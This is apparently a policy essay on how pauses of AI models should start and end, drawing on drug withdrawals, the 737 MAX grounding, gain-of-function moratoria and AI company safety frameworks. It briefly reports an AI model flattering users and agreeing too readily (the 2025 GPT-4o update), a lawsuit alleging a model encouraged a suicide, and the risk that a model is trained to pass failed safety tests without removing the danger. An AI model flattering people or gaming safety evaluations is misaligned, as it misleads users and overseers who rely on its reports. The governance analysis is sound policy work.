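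Tysabri, for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval in November 2004. Its makers suspended sales three months later, after two patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers then re-examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and put the risk at about one in 1,000. Tysabri returned in June 2006, with a registry that tracks every US patient who takes it. The pause lasted fifteen months, but it gave doctors and patients the risk estimate they needed to decide whether the drug was worth taking.

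The pause on Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, was much shorter. Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. On 18 July 2025 the FDA asked the maker, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but gave in three days later. On 28 July the FDA recommended resuming treatment for patients who could still walk, and the halt continued for those who could not. The first request was too broad because it covered many patients who were not like the two who died, but the FDA narrowed the pause after only ten days.

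In all three cases the company stopped sales itself and the FDA never withdrew the approval. This made it easier to bring the drug back, since the company only had to change the terms of an existing approval. Drugs can also return after a full withdrawal. Gyawali and colleagues mention a leukaemia drug that came back at a lower dose and a lung cancer drug that came back only for patients with a particular mutation.

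These cases are a good argument against rules that offer only "on" and "off". If evidence shows one group is at risk, a reversal rule should let decision-makers stop use in that group and continue it elsewhere. The return of Mythos 5 to a list of named institutions in June 2026 was a decision of this kind.

### What a provisional AI release needs

The drug cases suggest that a provisional release of an AI model should have three conditions, all fixed before the first user gets access.

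The first is a deadline after which a release ends by default. An accelerated approval continues until the FDA acts, so the drug's maker benefits when a trial runs late or the regulator is slow. Gyawali and colleagues cite earlier work that found half of confirming trials were still running three years after approval. If a model's release instead lapses after, say, six months unless the developer has passed the test, delay hurts the developer.

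The second condition is a named test, and a release is provisional only if someone can devise a feasible one. The test could require that an outside team find no jailbreak in 500 hours above level 2 on the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners have drafted. The rule should also specify what counts as failure and forbid the developer to substitute a better-looking result, such as the one from the subgroup of 87 women in the Makena case. The test should have started, or at least have testers and funding, before the release.

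The third is that the burden of proof stays with the developer after release. An inconclusive test should end the release, just as "square zero" was enough to end Makena's approval. The drawback is that whoever bears the burden usually also produces the evidence. When the FDA's advisers reviewed phenylephrine in the 1970s, six of the seven studies that supported it came from a company that sold it. The developer should therefore pay for the test, but somebody else should run it.

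The strongest objection to an automatic lapse is that it would remove good products for bad reasons. A test can run late because the testers are ill or the computers fail. In 2021, the FDA's advisers voted to keep four of the six cancer drug uses they reviewed, one of them by 8 to 0, although each had failed its trial. An automatic lapse would have taken all four away from patients. A rule could allow one extension of fixed length, available only if the test has already begun. It could also make the lapse partial, so that existing customers keep a restricted version while new sign-ups stop.

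### Where the comparison fails

AI companies replace their products much faster than drug makers do. In the sample of failed cancer drugs, the median time from accelerated approval to a final outcome, or to the end of the study, was 3.9 years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had decided by the end of the month not to release its successor. By the time a two-year confirming trial ended, nobody would be using the model it tested, so the tests have to finish within weeks. A developer could also avoid a failing result by replacing the model just before the deadline, so the conditions should carry over to any successor that relies on the same safeguards.

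AI also lacks anything like a trial's endpoints, the outcomes measured in every patient. A drug trial counts deaths in two randomly chosen groups, and doctors examine every patient. Even then, rare harms are easy to miss. If a drug causes a fatal infection in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of seeing no case at all, and it takes about 3,000 patients to reduce that chance to 5%. A popular AI model reaches millions of people within days, which is a large enough sample, but the developer may never find out that somebody used the model in an attack. Harms are also less independent among AI users than among patients, because one person who finds a jailbreak can publish it for everyone, while one patient's side effect doesn't spread to others taking the drug. Six months without a reported harm are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than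 for a drug.

The largest difference between drugs and AI models is misuse. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, who has at least heard of the risks and usually has a doctor, while a cyberattack made with an AI model harms people who never agreed to the risk. Lotronex and Tysabri could return to the market because doctors could identify the patients most likely to benefit and keep the drugs from everyone else. An AI company can't examine its users in the same way, and an attacker will lie about who they are.

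In 2005 Congress restricted pseudoephedrine, an effective decongestant, because people were also using it to make methamphetamine. The law moved it behind the pharmacy counter, so that honest customers could still buy it but bulk buyers would find it harder. As DePeau-Wilson recounts, manufacturers then reformulated their cold medicines with phenylephrine, and pharmacists soon heard from customers that the new versions didn't work. Restricting an AI model will also push some users towards whatever substitute is easiest to get. Before deciding, a company or regulator should find out what that substitute is, because it may be a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw.

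## How a pause should end

The orders that suspended Claude Fable 5 and the vaccine Ixchiq had no end date. That is understandable in an emergency, because nobody yet knows how long a repair will take. But without a rule for ending a pause, nobody knows who has to do what before work can resume.

### Four ways to end a pause

The simplest rule is to resume work on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone has learned. A pause can also last until someone certifies that a list of conditions has been met, or until the decider grants a fresh approval, as if for a new product. Or it can have a limited term that a vote can renew.

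| How the pause ends | If nobody acts | Error this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Work resumes on the date | Missed danger |
| List of conditions | Work stays stopped until somebody certifies the last item | False alarm |
| Fresh approval | Work stays stopped until somebody applies and the decider agrees | False alarm |
| Renewal by vote | Work resumes when the term runs out | Missed danger |

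A pause continues by default whether ending it requires meeting a list of conditions or getting a fresh approval, but a fresh approval gives the decider more freedom. With a list, the decider has to lift the pause once every condition is met. With a fresh approval, the decider can refuse for a reason unrelated to the pause or ask for something new, as the Commerce Department did when it lifted the Fable 5 controls in return for promises about future models.

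A pause with a fixed end date often leads to a vote on renewal when the date arrives, much as a renewable term does, because whoever had the power to impose the pause can usually impose another.

### Conditions that somebody can meet

When the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the test for letting it fly again was vague at first and very detailed by the end. Two of the aircraft had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model three days after the second crash. In the emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting administrator justified the grounding by citing wreckage and satellite data that pointed only to the "possibility of a shared cause".

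The order had no end date. The administrator would rescind it once they found that the ban was "no longer necessary to address an emergency related to safety in air commerce". This condition is about as vague as OpenAI's September 2026 promise to resume training when it is confident in its safeguards.

The conditions for lifting the 737 MAX grounding became specific during the pause. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues the agency identified while working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels. Boeing rewrote the flight control software to use two computers at once, and the first round of tests on how it handled failures ended in November 2019. Crews from four airlines tried the new procedures that December. Certification test flights took place in summer 2020, followed by public comments on the design changes and pilot training. The FAA lifted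 the grounding on 18 November 2020, after twenty months.

Much of this was possible only because the order had an exception that let Boeing and the airlines get permits for flights without passengers. These included test flights, which could still produce the evidence needed to end the pause. A pause on an AI model needs a similar exception that lets testers run the model in a closed environment.

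The FAA did not let Boeing certify its own repair. Its head, Stephen Dickson, told a House committee in December 2019 that the agency was "not delegating anything to Boeing" (*Statement of Stephen M. Dickson*). A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the changes, and the FAA dealt with all of the board's recommendations on returning the aircraft to service before it lifted the order. Dickson also made it a condition that he fly the aircraft himself and be willing to put his own family on it. Nobody else could check that willingness, but the condition was added to the other tests, so it could only make the return harder.

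Dickson also told the committee that the process was "not guided by a calendar or schedule". Boeing had said it hoped for approval of its software by the middle of that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019) reports that the agency called this schedule unrealistic and worried that some of Boeing's public statements seemed meant to rush the regulator. The certification flights were still six months away. If the FAA had set a six-month limit in March 2019, airlines could have resumed flying the plane in September, before even the first round of software tests was complete.

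The grounding also ended gradually. Under the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), the general ban ended, but each of the 72 American aircraft still needed new software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a trial flight before it could carry passengers again. The FAA also set special training for pilots and inspected newly built aircraft one by one.

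Other regulators made their own decisions. Within days of the grounding, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, set four conditions, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. The first was that investigators sufficiently understood both accidents. The others concerned the agency's own approval of the design changes, a wider review of the design, and pilot training. EASA flew its own tests and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. China was then the only major authority that had not cleared it, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Separate certifiers make it less likely that one regulator's mistake will put a dangerous product back everywhere, but the pause lasts longer wherever the regulator is slowest.

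Italy's data protection authority used a list of conditions to end a much shorter pause. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority published the list on 12 April, and the service returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

The authority didn't require OpenAI to meet every demand before the pause ended. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, give them a way to object, and ask users their age. It had until 31 May to submit a plan for a proper age check and until the end of September to introduce it. The authority also allowed OpenAI to delete the data if it could not correct false statements that ChatGPT generated about a person. OpenAI said that correction was not technically feasible, so without that alternative the pause might have lasted until someone found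 a way to do it.

Those conditions were easy to check, since an official can look at a website and see whether it has the right notice and form. Verifying that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack takes longer. The same order of events could still work for AI safety, as long as failing to meet the conditions left until after the restart would do little damage in the meantime.

### Waiting for a policy

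In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Scientists call this "gain-of-function" research. The White House also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had finished a review and adopted a new policy.

Only the government could meet that condition, so a laboratory had no way to shorten the wait, however safe its methods were. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its new rules on 19 December 2017, the day the pause ended. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later let ten of them continue as exceptions. This reduced the harm of stopping safe work, but it also meant that much of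 the research restarted before the new rules existed.

A requirement for fresh approval replaced the pause, so a project likely to create an enhanced pandemic virus now needed a special review by the health department before it could get funding. Among other things, reviewers asked whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. This permanently changed the default for this research. Before 2014, a project went ahead if it passed the ordinary funding process, but after 2017 researchers had to justify each of the riskiest projects individually.

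President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" again in May 2025. The executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy, but the suspension was to last "at least until" the policy was complete. The office missed the deadline in early September, which prolonged the pause. The delay hurt the laboratories but had no consequences for the office.

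An AI company that pauses "until we have updated our safety framework" would be using the same kind of condition. Anyone can check whether the company has published a new framework, but a new framework doesn't show that the paused model is safe, and the company can end the pause whenever it likes by publishing one. This kind of condition works only if the new policy includes a test for each project or model, as the 2017 rules did.

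### A date that keeps moving

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on the commercial growing of genetically modified crops, with almost 56% in favour. Unlike the other pauses described here, this one had an expiry date from the start. Parliament has since extended it five times, and it now runs to the end of 2030.

In the first years of Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified crops, the government commissioned a national research programme on their risks and benefits. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment, but parliament still extended the ban to the end of 2017. Nobody had specified in 2005 which findings would end the ban, so the research had no formal bearing on the vote.

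The extensions may not have been mistakes. Many Swiss consumers didn't want the crops, farmers saw an advantage in selling food as free of genetic modification, and a democracy is entitled to ban something because people dislike it. But a pause that began as time to study a risk had become a decision about preferences, and the expiry dates didn't prevent this.

In theory, renewal votes should remove mistaken pauses quickly. Suppose the panel of nine from the earlier voting example has to renew a pause every year by simple majority, and each member judges afresh with a 70% chance of being right. A mistaken pause has only a 10% chance of surviving the first vote. But a justified pause has only a 59% chance of surviving five votes, because the panel could wrongly end it at any of them. The Swiss votes were not independent of each other in this way. The same parties answered to much the same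 voters each time, so the first extension made the later ones easy to predict.

### Restart tests in AI proposals

Proposals for pausing AI tend to describe the stop in far more detail than the restart. Four of them show the range.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once "certain safety thresholds are reached".

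In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, until development could continue without catastrophic risk. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) supports a ban of this kind until there is "a science of how to safely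 build powerful AI".

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes something much smaller in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include a short wait for each new model. He suggests that for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company should not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a government agency could extend the wait. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

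| Proposal | Can the condition be met? | Who certifies it? | Can anyone check it during the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Yes, if engineers can repair the fault | The developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Yes, by testing the contained model |
| Superintelligence statement | Public support could come; scientific consensus may not | It names nobody | Polls can measure support, but nobody can test a system that doesn't exist |
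| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody knows yet | Ultimately the member governments | Inspectors can confirm that training has stopped more easily than that restarting is safe |
| Amodei's waiting period | Always, because time passes | Nobody, unless an agency extends the wait | Yes, with access inside the company |

**Coordinated pausing** has the most usable restart test, because it concerns a model that exists and has failed a known set of tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming may need to be higher than the standard for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. The earlier cost formulas also have a gap between their two thresholds, but for a different reason. Here, the gap is needed because engineers could otherwise train the model to pass the tests it had failed without removing the underlying danger.

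Read literally, the proposed pause would also forbid fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with more examples, because it covers all further training of the failed model. But fine-tuning is one of the main ways Alaga and Schuett suggest for making the model safe. A rule needs to exempt this work, as the FAA exempted test flights, and somebody has to check that the exempt training is a repair and not ordinary development.

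Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who decides when work can resume. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. If the developers sign an agreement, they decide together, which could breach competition law and would also let a rival vote to keep the leader paused. In the third version, a single auditor tests every company's models and decides. In the fourth, a regulator decides on an auditor's advice. They find the third version particularly promising because an auditor is more independent than the developers and the arrangement is more likely to happen than a law. They admit that whoever decides will probably need discretion. Even so, the auditor could at least publish the tests before the pause begins.

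The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't specify who has to agree or how many. If nearly every AI researcher must agree, a small group of holdouts could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If a government picks the experts who must agree, it can end the ban by picking different ones. A treaty could make the condition checkable by naming a body of scientists, the question they vote on and the share of votes required, though people would then fight over who sits on the body.

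The harder problem is getting evidence that superintelligence would be safe. Boeing's engineers could fly the repaired aircraft before anyone allowed passengers on it, but researchers can't test the safety of superintelligence without building it, so any consensus would have to rest on theory and on weaker systems. The short public statement was not meant as a draft law, and it would be unfair to judge it as one. But anyone who turns it into a law will have to decide what tests on weaker systems could show about superintelligence.

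A treaty needs a way to verify that its members are keeping to the pause, which is a different task from finding out whether the pause should end. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out tools for verification, such as chips with built-in limits, a register of where chips are, and audits of data centres. Inspectors could use these tools to find a country secretly training a large model, but not to find out whether a large model had become safe to train.

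A fixed limit on computing power can also weaken over time. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability, so they can build more dangerous models without exceeding the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a panel of experts to revise it regularly. If the panel can't agree, the pause stays in force but gradually permits the activity it was meant to stop. Rules that define a pause by a numerical limit should specify what happens to the limit if the panel deadlocks. A cautious default would be for it to fall by a set amount each year unless the panel votes otherwise.

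**The waiting period.** By contrast, the strengths of Amodei's wait are that everybody knows it will end and nobody has to agree that the model is safe. The open questions are which models count as significantly more capable and when the wait begins. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger it.

The wait would also delay AI progress by less than its critics want. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimates are not independent, since both use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works. Lifland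 also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily. Häggström (2026) considers that hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, but Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. The company has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland says the delay lasted six weeks, while other research continued, and calculates that it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

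Like any pause, the wait is worth little unless somebody uses it to examine the model. Amodei's other proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous internal use, could ensure this. The 60 days would then be a minimum wait, with a separate decision about safety. But unless the law extends the wait until the assessment is complete, the company may by default use the model after day 60 even if the assessment isn't finished.

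To check compliance, someone has to see what a company does internally. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the access that employees have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. These disclosures would show how much computing power goes into making models more capable, and the evaluators could find out which models were helping with that work.

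### Could a pause become permanent by accident?

The usual objection to vague conditions is that a pause might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives most of the recent progress in AI and depends on momentum. If a pause scares investors away, restarting will be hard even after everyone agrees it is safe.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, raises a related worry in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), where he calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. In the online exchange *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a critic argued that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation. Leicht replied that the situation could worsen instead. AI companies would take a large financial hit and some of their computing power would go to other uses, but people would now know that advanced AI was possible.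 Motivated groups would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to escape the pause.

These two objections conflict, since wolajacy fears that nobody will restart and Leicht is confident that somebody will. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, agrees with Leicht but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever, so the risk of stopping for an extremely long time is low.

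The historical cases suggest that the length of a pause depends a lot on who wants it to end. Airlines around the world had 390 grounded aircraft and strong reasons to press for their return. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. Few Swiss farmers were campaigning to grow modified crops, and the ban on growing them is more than twenty years old. Expiry dates don't explain the difference, since the Swiss ban had one and the grounding didn't. Advanced AI has rich and determined supporters, so Grace is probably right that a general pause would not last forever through neglect, but a pause on a small company's model, or on a kind of research that makes no money, could last that long.

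A vague condition can also end a pause too early. Westover criticises rules that let a company deploy a model only after it has made a convincing argument that the model is safe. He writes that nobody knows how to make such an argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the result will depend on judgement, and the pressure to continue will be strong. He lists excessive pauses as a lesser problem and expects dangerous models to get through with "a stamp of approval". Whether a vague condition ends a pause too early or too late therefore depends on who decides that it is met. A company that loses money every week of a pause will tend to decide that it is. If a treaty requires many governments to agree that the condition is met, they may never do so, as the long whaling moratorium suggests.

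Supporters of conditions reply that a fixed end date gives a company less reason to hurry. Suppose a pause costs a company $10 million a week, and a repair takes four weeks with its best engineers or ten weeks without them. If the pause ends when the repair passes its tests, hurrying saves the company $60 million. If the pause ends after six weeks either way, hurrying saves nothing, and the company can restart with the repair unfinished. OpenAI's two-week halt in July 2026 had this weakness, although the company had other reasons to fix the problem.

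This reply seems right for faults that the paused company can repair. It is much weaker when the company can't do anything to meet the condition, as with the virus laboratories waiting for a government policy. In such cases a deadline is useful, but it should apply to the body causing the delay. For example, a rule could give an auditor 30 days to answer a company that claims to have met its conditions. The auditor would have to lift the pause or name the condition that had failed and the evidence for it. If the auditor missed the deadline, the model would stay offline so that the company couldn't profit from the delay. The case would then go to a second reviewer, who would have another 30 days, so that the auditor couldn't extend the pause by doing nothing.

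The rule should also prevent quiet additions to the conditions for ending a pause. It could fix the list within two weeks of the start of the pause and allow new items only when testers find a new danger. The FAA's list for the 737 MAX grew as investigators learned more about the aircraft, and forbidding that would have been foolish, but each addition concerned the aircraft's safety. If a certifier wants promises about other products, it can ask for them separately while the repaired model goes back into use.

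## Who inside an AI company can overrule a safety decision

Restart conditions or a deadline for an auditor constrain a company only if nobody inside it can overrule the result. At most AI companies somebody can, usually the chief executive or other top managers. The companies' safety frameworks set out these powers, some much more clearly than others.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could contribute to severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards first. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints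 the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

Leadership can decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents the advisers from causing a pause by doing nothing, but it also means a release can go ahead without their recommendation.

A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary", but a release doesn't have to wait for the board. Overruling a "do not release" therefore takes one person's decision, the same as overruling a "release". In either case, the leadership doesn't need a second signature, a waiting period or a written reply to the advisers.

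The standard of proof is more cautious before a release than after it. To recommend deploying a model with dangerous capabilities, the group must be confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If staff later find "reasonable evidence" that the safeguards aren't working, OpenAI promises to validate the information and review the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to take the model offline in the meantime. The group can consider an urgent report on a fast track, but neither it nor its chair can withdraw a model alone, and the chair must coordinate any immediate action with the leadership.

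OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major deployments, it also publishes its test results and its reasons for deploying. It doesn't promise to do the same when it refuses to release a model, although it did explain its refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It also doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation, so if the leadership released a model against the group's advice, the public could read the leadership's reasons without learning that the group had objected.

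A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), addresses Californian and European legal requirements. Under it, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This is a good idea for any reversal rule, because staff name the grounds for reconsidering a release before they have a product to defend. If the justification fails, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model. The document refers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for who makes the decision.

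GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the framework's highest level of danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI paused some work and slowed the model down, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the critical threshold. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the phased release began two days later.

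So the company became more certain of the danger while it moved from holding the model back to releasing it. This is consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. But the decision then depends entirely on the judgement about safeguards, which is the one the chief executive can make against advice. Outsiders can't tell from the outcome alone whether the advisers agreed.

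The advisers also depend on other staff for their evidence. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Either way, leaders who can reorganise the testers can weaken a warning before it reaches the advisers. The rules may soon change too, since OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

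### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with deployment and development. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors.

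The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. This rule makes it hardest for Anthropic to use its most tempting argument, that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

Naming two deciders suggests that both have to agree, which would give the officer a veto over a release. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The natural default is that nothing changes, so a new model stays unreleased and a model already in use stays in use. Requiring both signatures would therefore help prevent the release of a dangerous model but make it harder to withdraw one after release. Adding a sentence that allows either of them to withdraw a model alone would fix this.

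According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, which leaves the decision to whoever is running the company.

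Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in recording its reasons. It publishes each Risk Report, with redactions, which explains why the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees see the full text. The board and the trust receive the internal criticism along with the decision, so the directors can read objections that the chief executive rejected, though usually after the decision is made. The trust can also request a review by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. These reviewers have no veto. Anthropic gives them 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive when the model is already in use.

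The other two frameworks are vaguer. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches what the company calls a critical capability level cannot go into general release until an internal governance body accepts the written case for its safety. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, staff make a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

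| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No special procedure; the board and trust must approve some decisions in advance |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | No special procedure |
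| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | No special procedure |

None of the four companies has a harder procedure for releasing a model after an internal refusal. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, a new release needs someone's approval, so a refusal stands if nobody acts. But the people who refused can reverse their decision as easily as they made it.

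### How firmly companies promise to stop

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning.

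Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas. That is encouraging in a way, because a company can write down who holds a veto without waiting for any scientific advance.

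Under the benchmark for halting development, a company's framework should commit it to pausing until it can achieve the safeguards that a model's abilities call for. Most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. With wording like this, a manager can continue development without overruling anything or breaking a promise that an employee who wants to stop could point to. Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry.

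The study also scored companies on having an executive whose job is to manage risk, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

These percentages grade written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Scoring also took judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped with the grading. A stricter or more lenient grader would change every score, but probably not enough to find a clear veto where a company has written "may consider". The grades also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

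### Two reversals of GPT-4o

In 2025, OpenAI reversed two of its decisions about GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. Neither reversal tested the formal override rules, because the *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harms.

The first began with an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or planning something rash. By OpenAI's account, a few expert testers had reported beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The company had no test for flattery. It released the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

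Complaints and mocking screenshots spread over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The new version was easy to withdraw because the old one was ready to use and almost nobody defended the change.

Before the release, a hunch had to outweigh favourable statistics to stop it, and those statistics partly measured how much users enjoyed being flattered. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. This lowers the standard of proof for stopping a launch, to prevent the same mistake.

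The second reversal was in the opposite direction and concerned a product decision, not a safety one. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. Many users objected because they had built their work around the old model or had grown attached to it. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers would get it back, and within a week they could select it again. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice.

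OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 without anyone having to show that it was safe. Later that month, the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI disputes the allegation. Customers who missed the model could cancel their subscriptions, but people in that family's position had no part in the argument over bringing it back.

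User pressure worked quickly in both cases, but it reflected what users liked, and in April that matched safety only after the flattery had become embarrassing. A company that withdraws a popular model for safety reasons should expect a protest like the one in August within hours. It should decide beforehand who may respond, and the people responsible for subscriptions should not have the power to restore the model.

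### How the burden of proof shifted before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the rocket joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. The seals had leaked worst on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

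NASA managers on the conference call attacked Thiokol's recommendation against launching. One asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled, but also that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers argued against launching until they saw that arguing was useless, and the senior manager present told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

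NASA's reviews normally required a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to show that it would fail, and they couldn't. The contractor's head of engineering later testified that NASA had never made such a demand of him before. The burden of proof changed through the questions people asked, without any announcement, and the managers treated the engineers' uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

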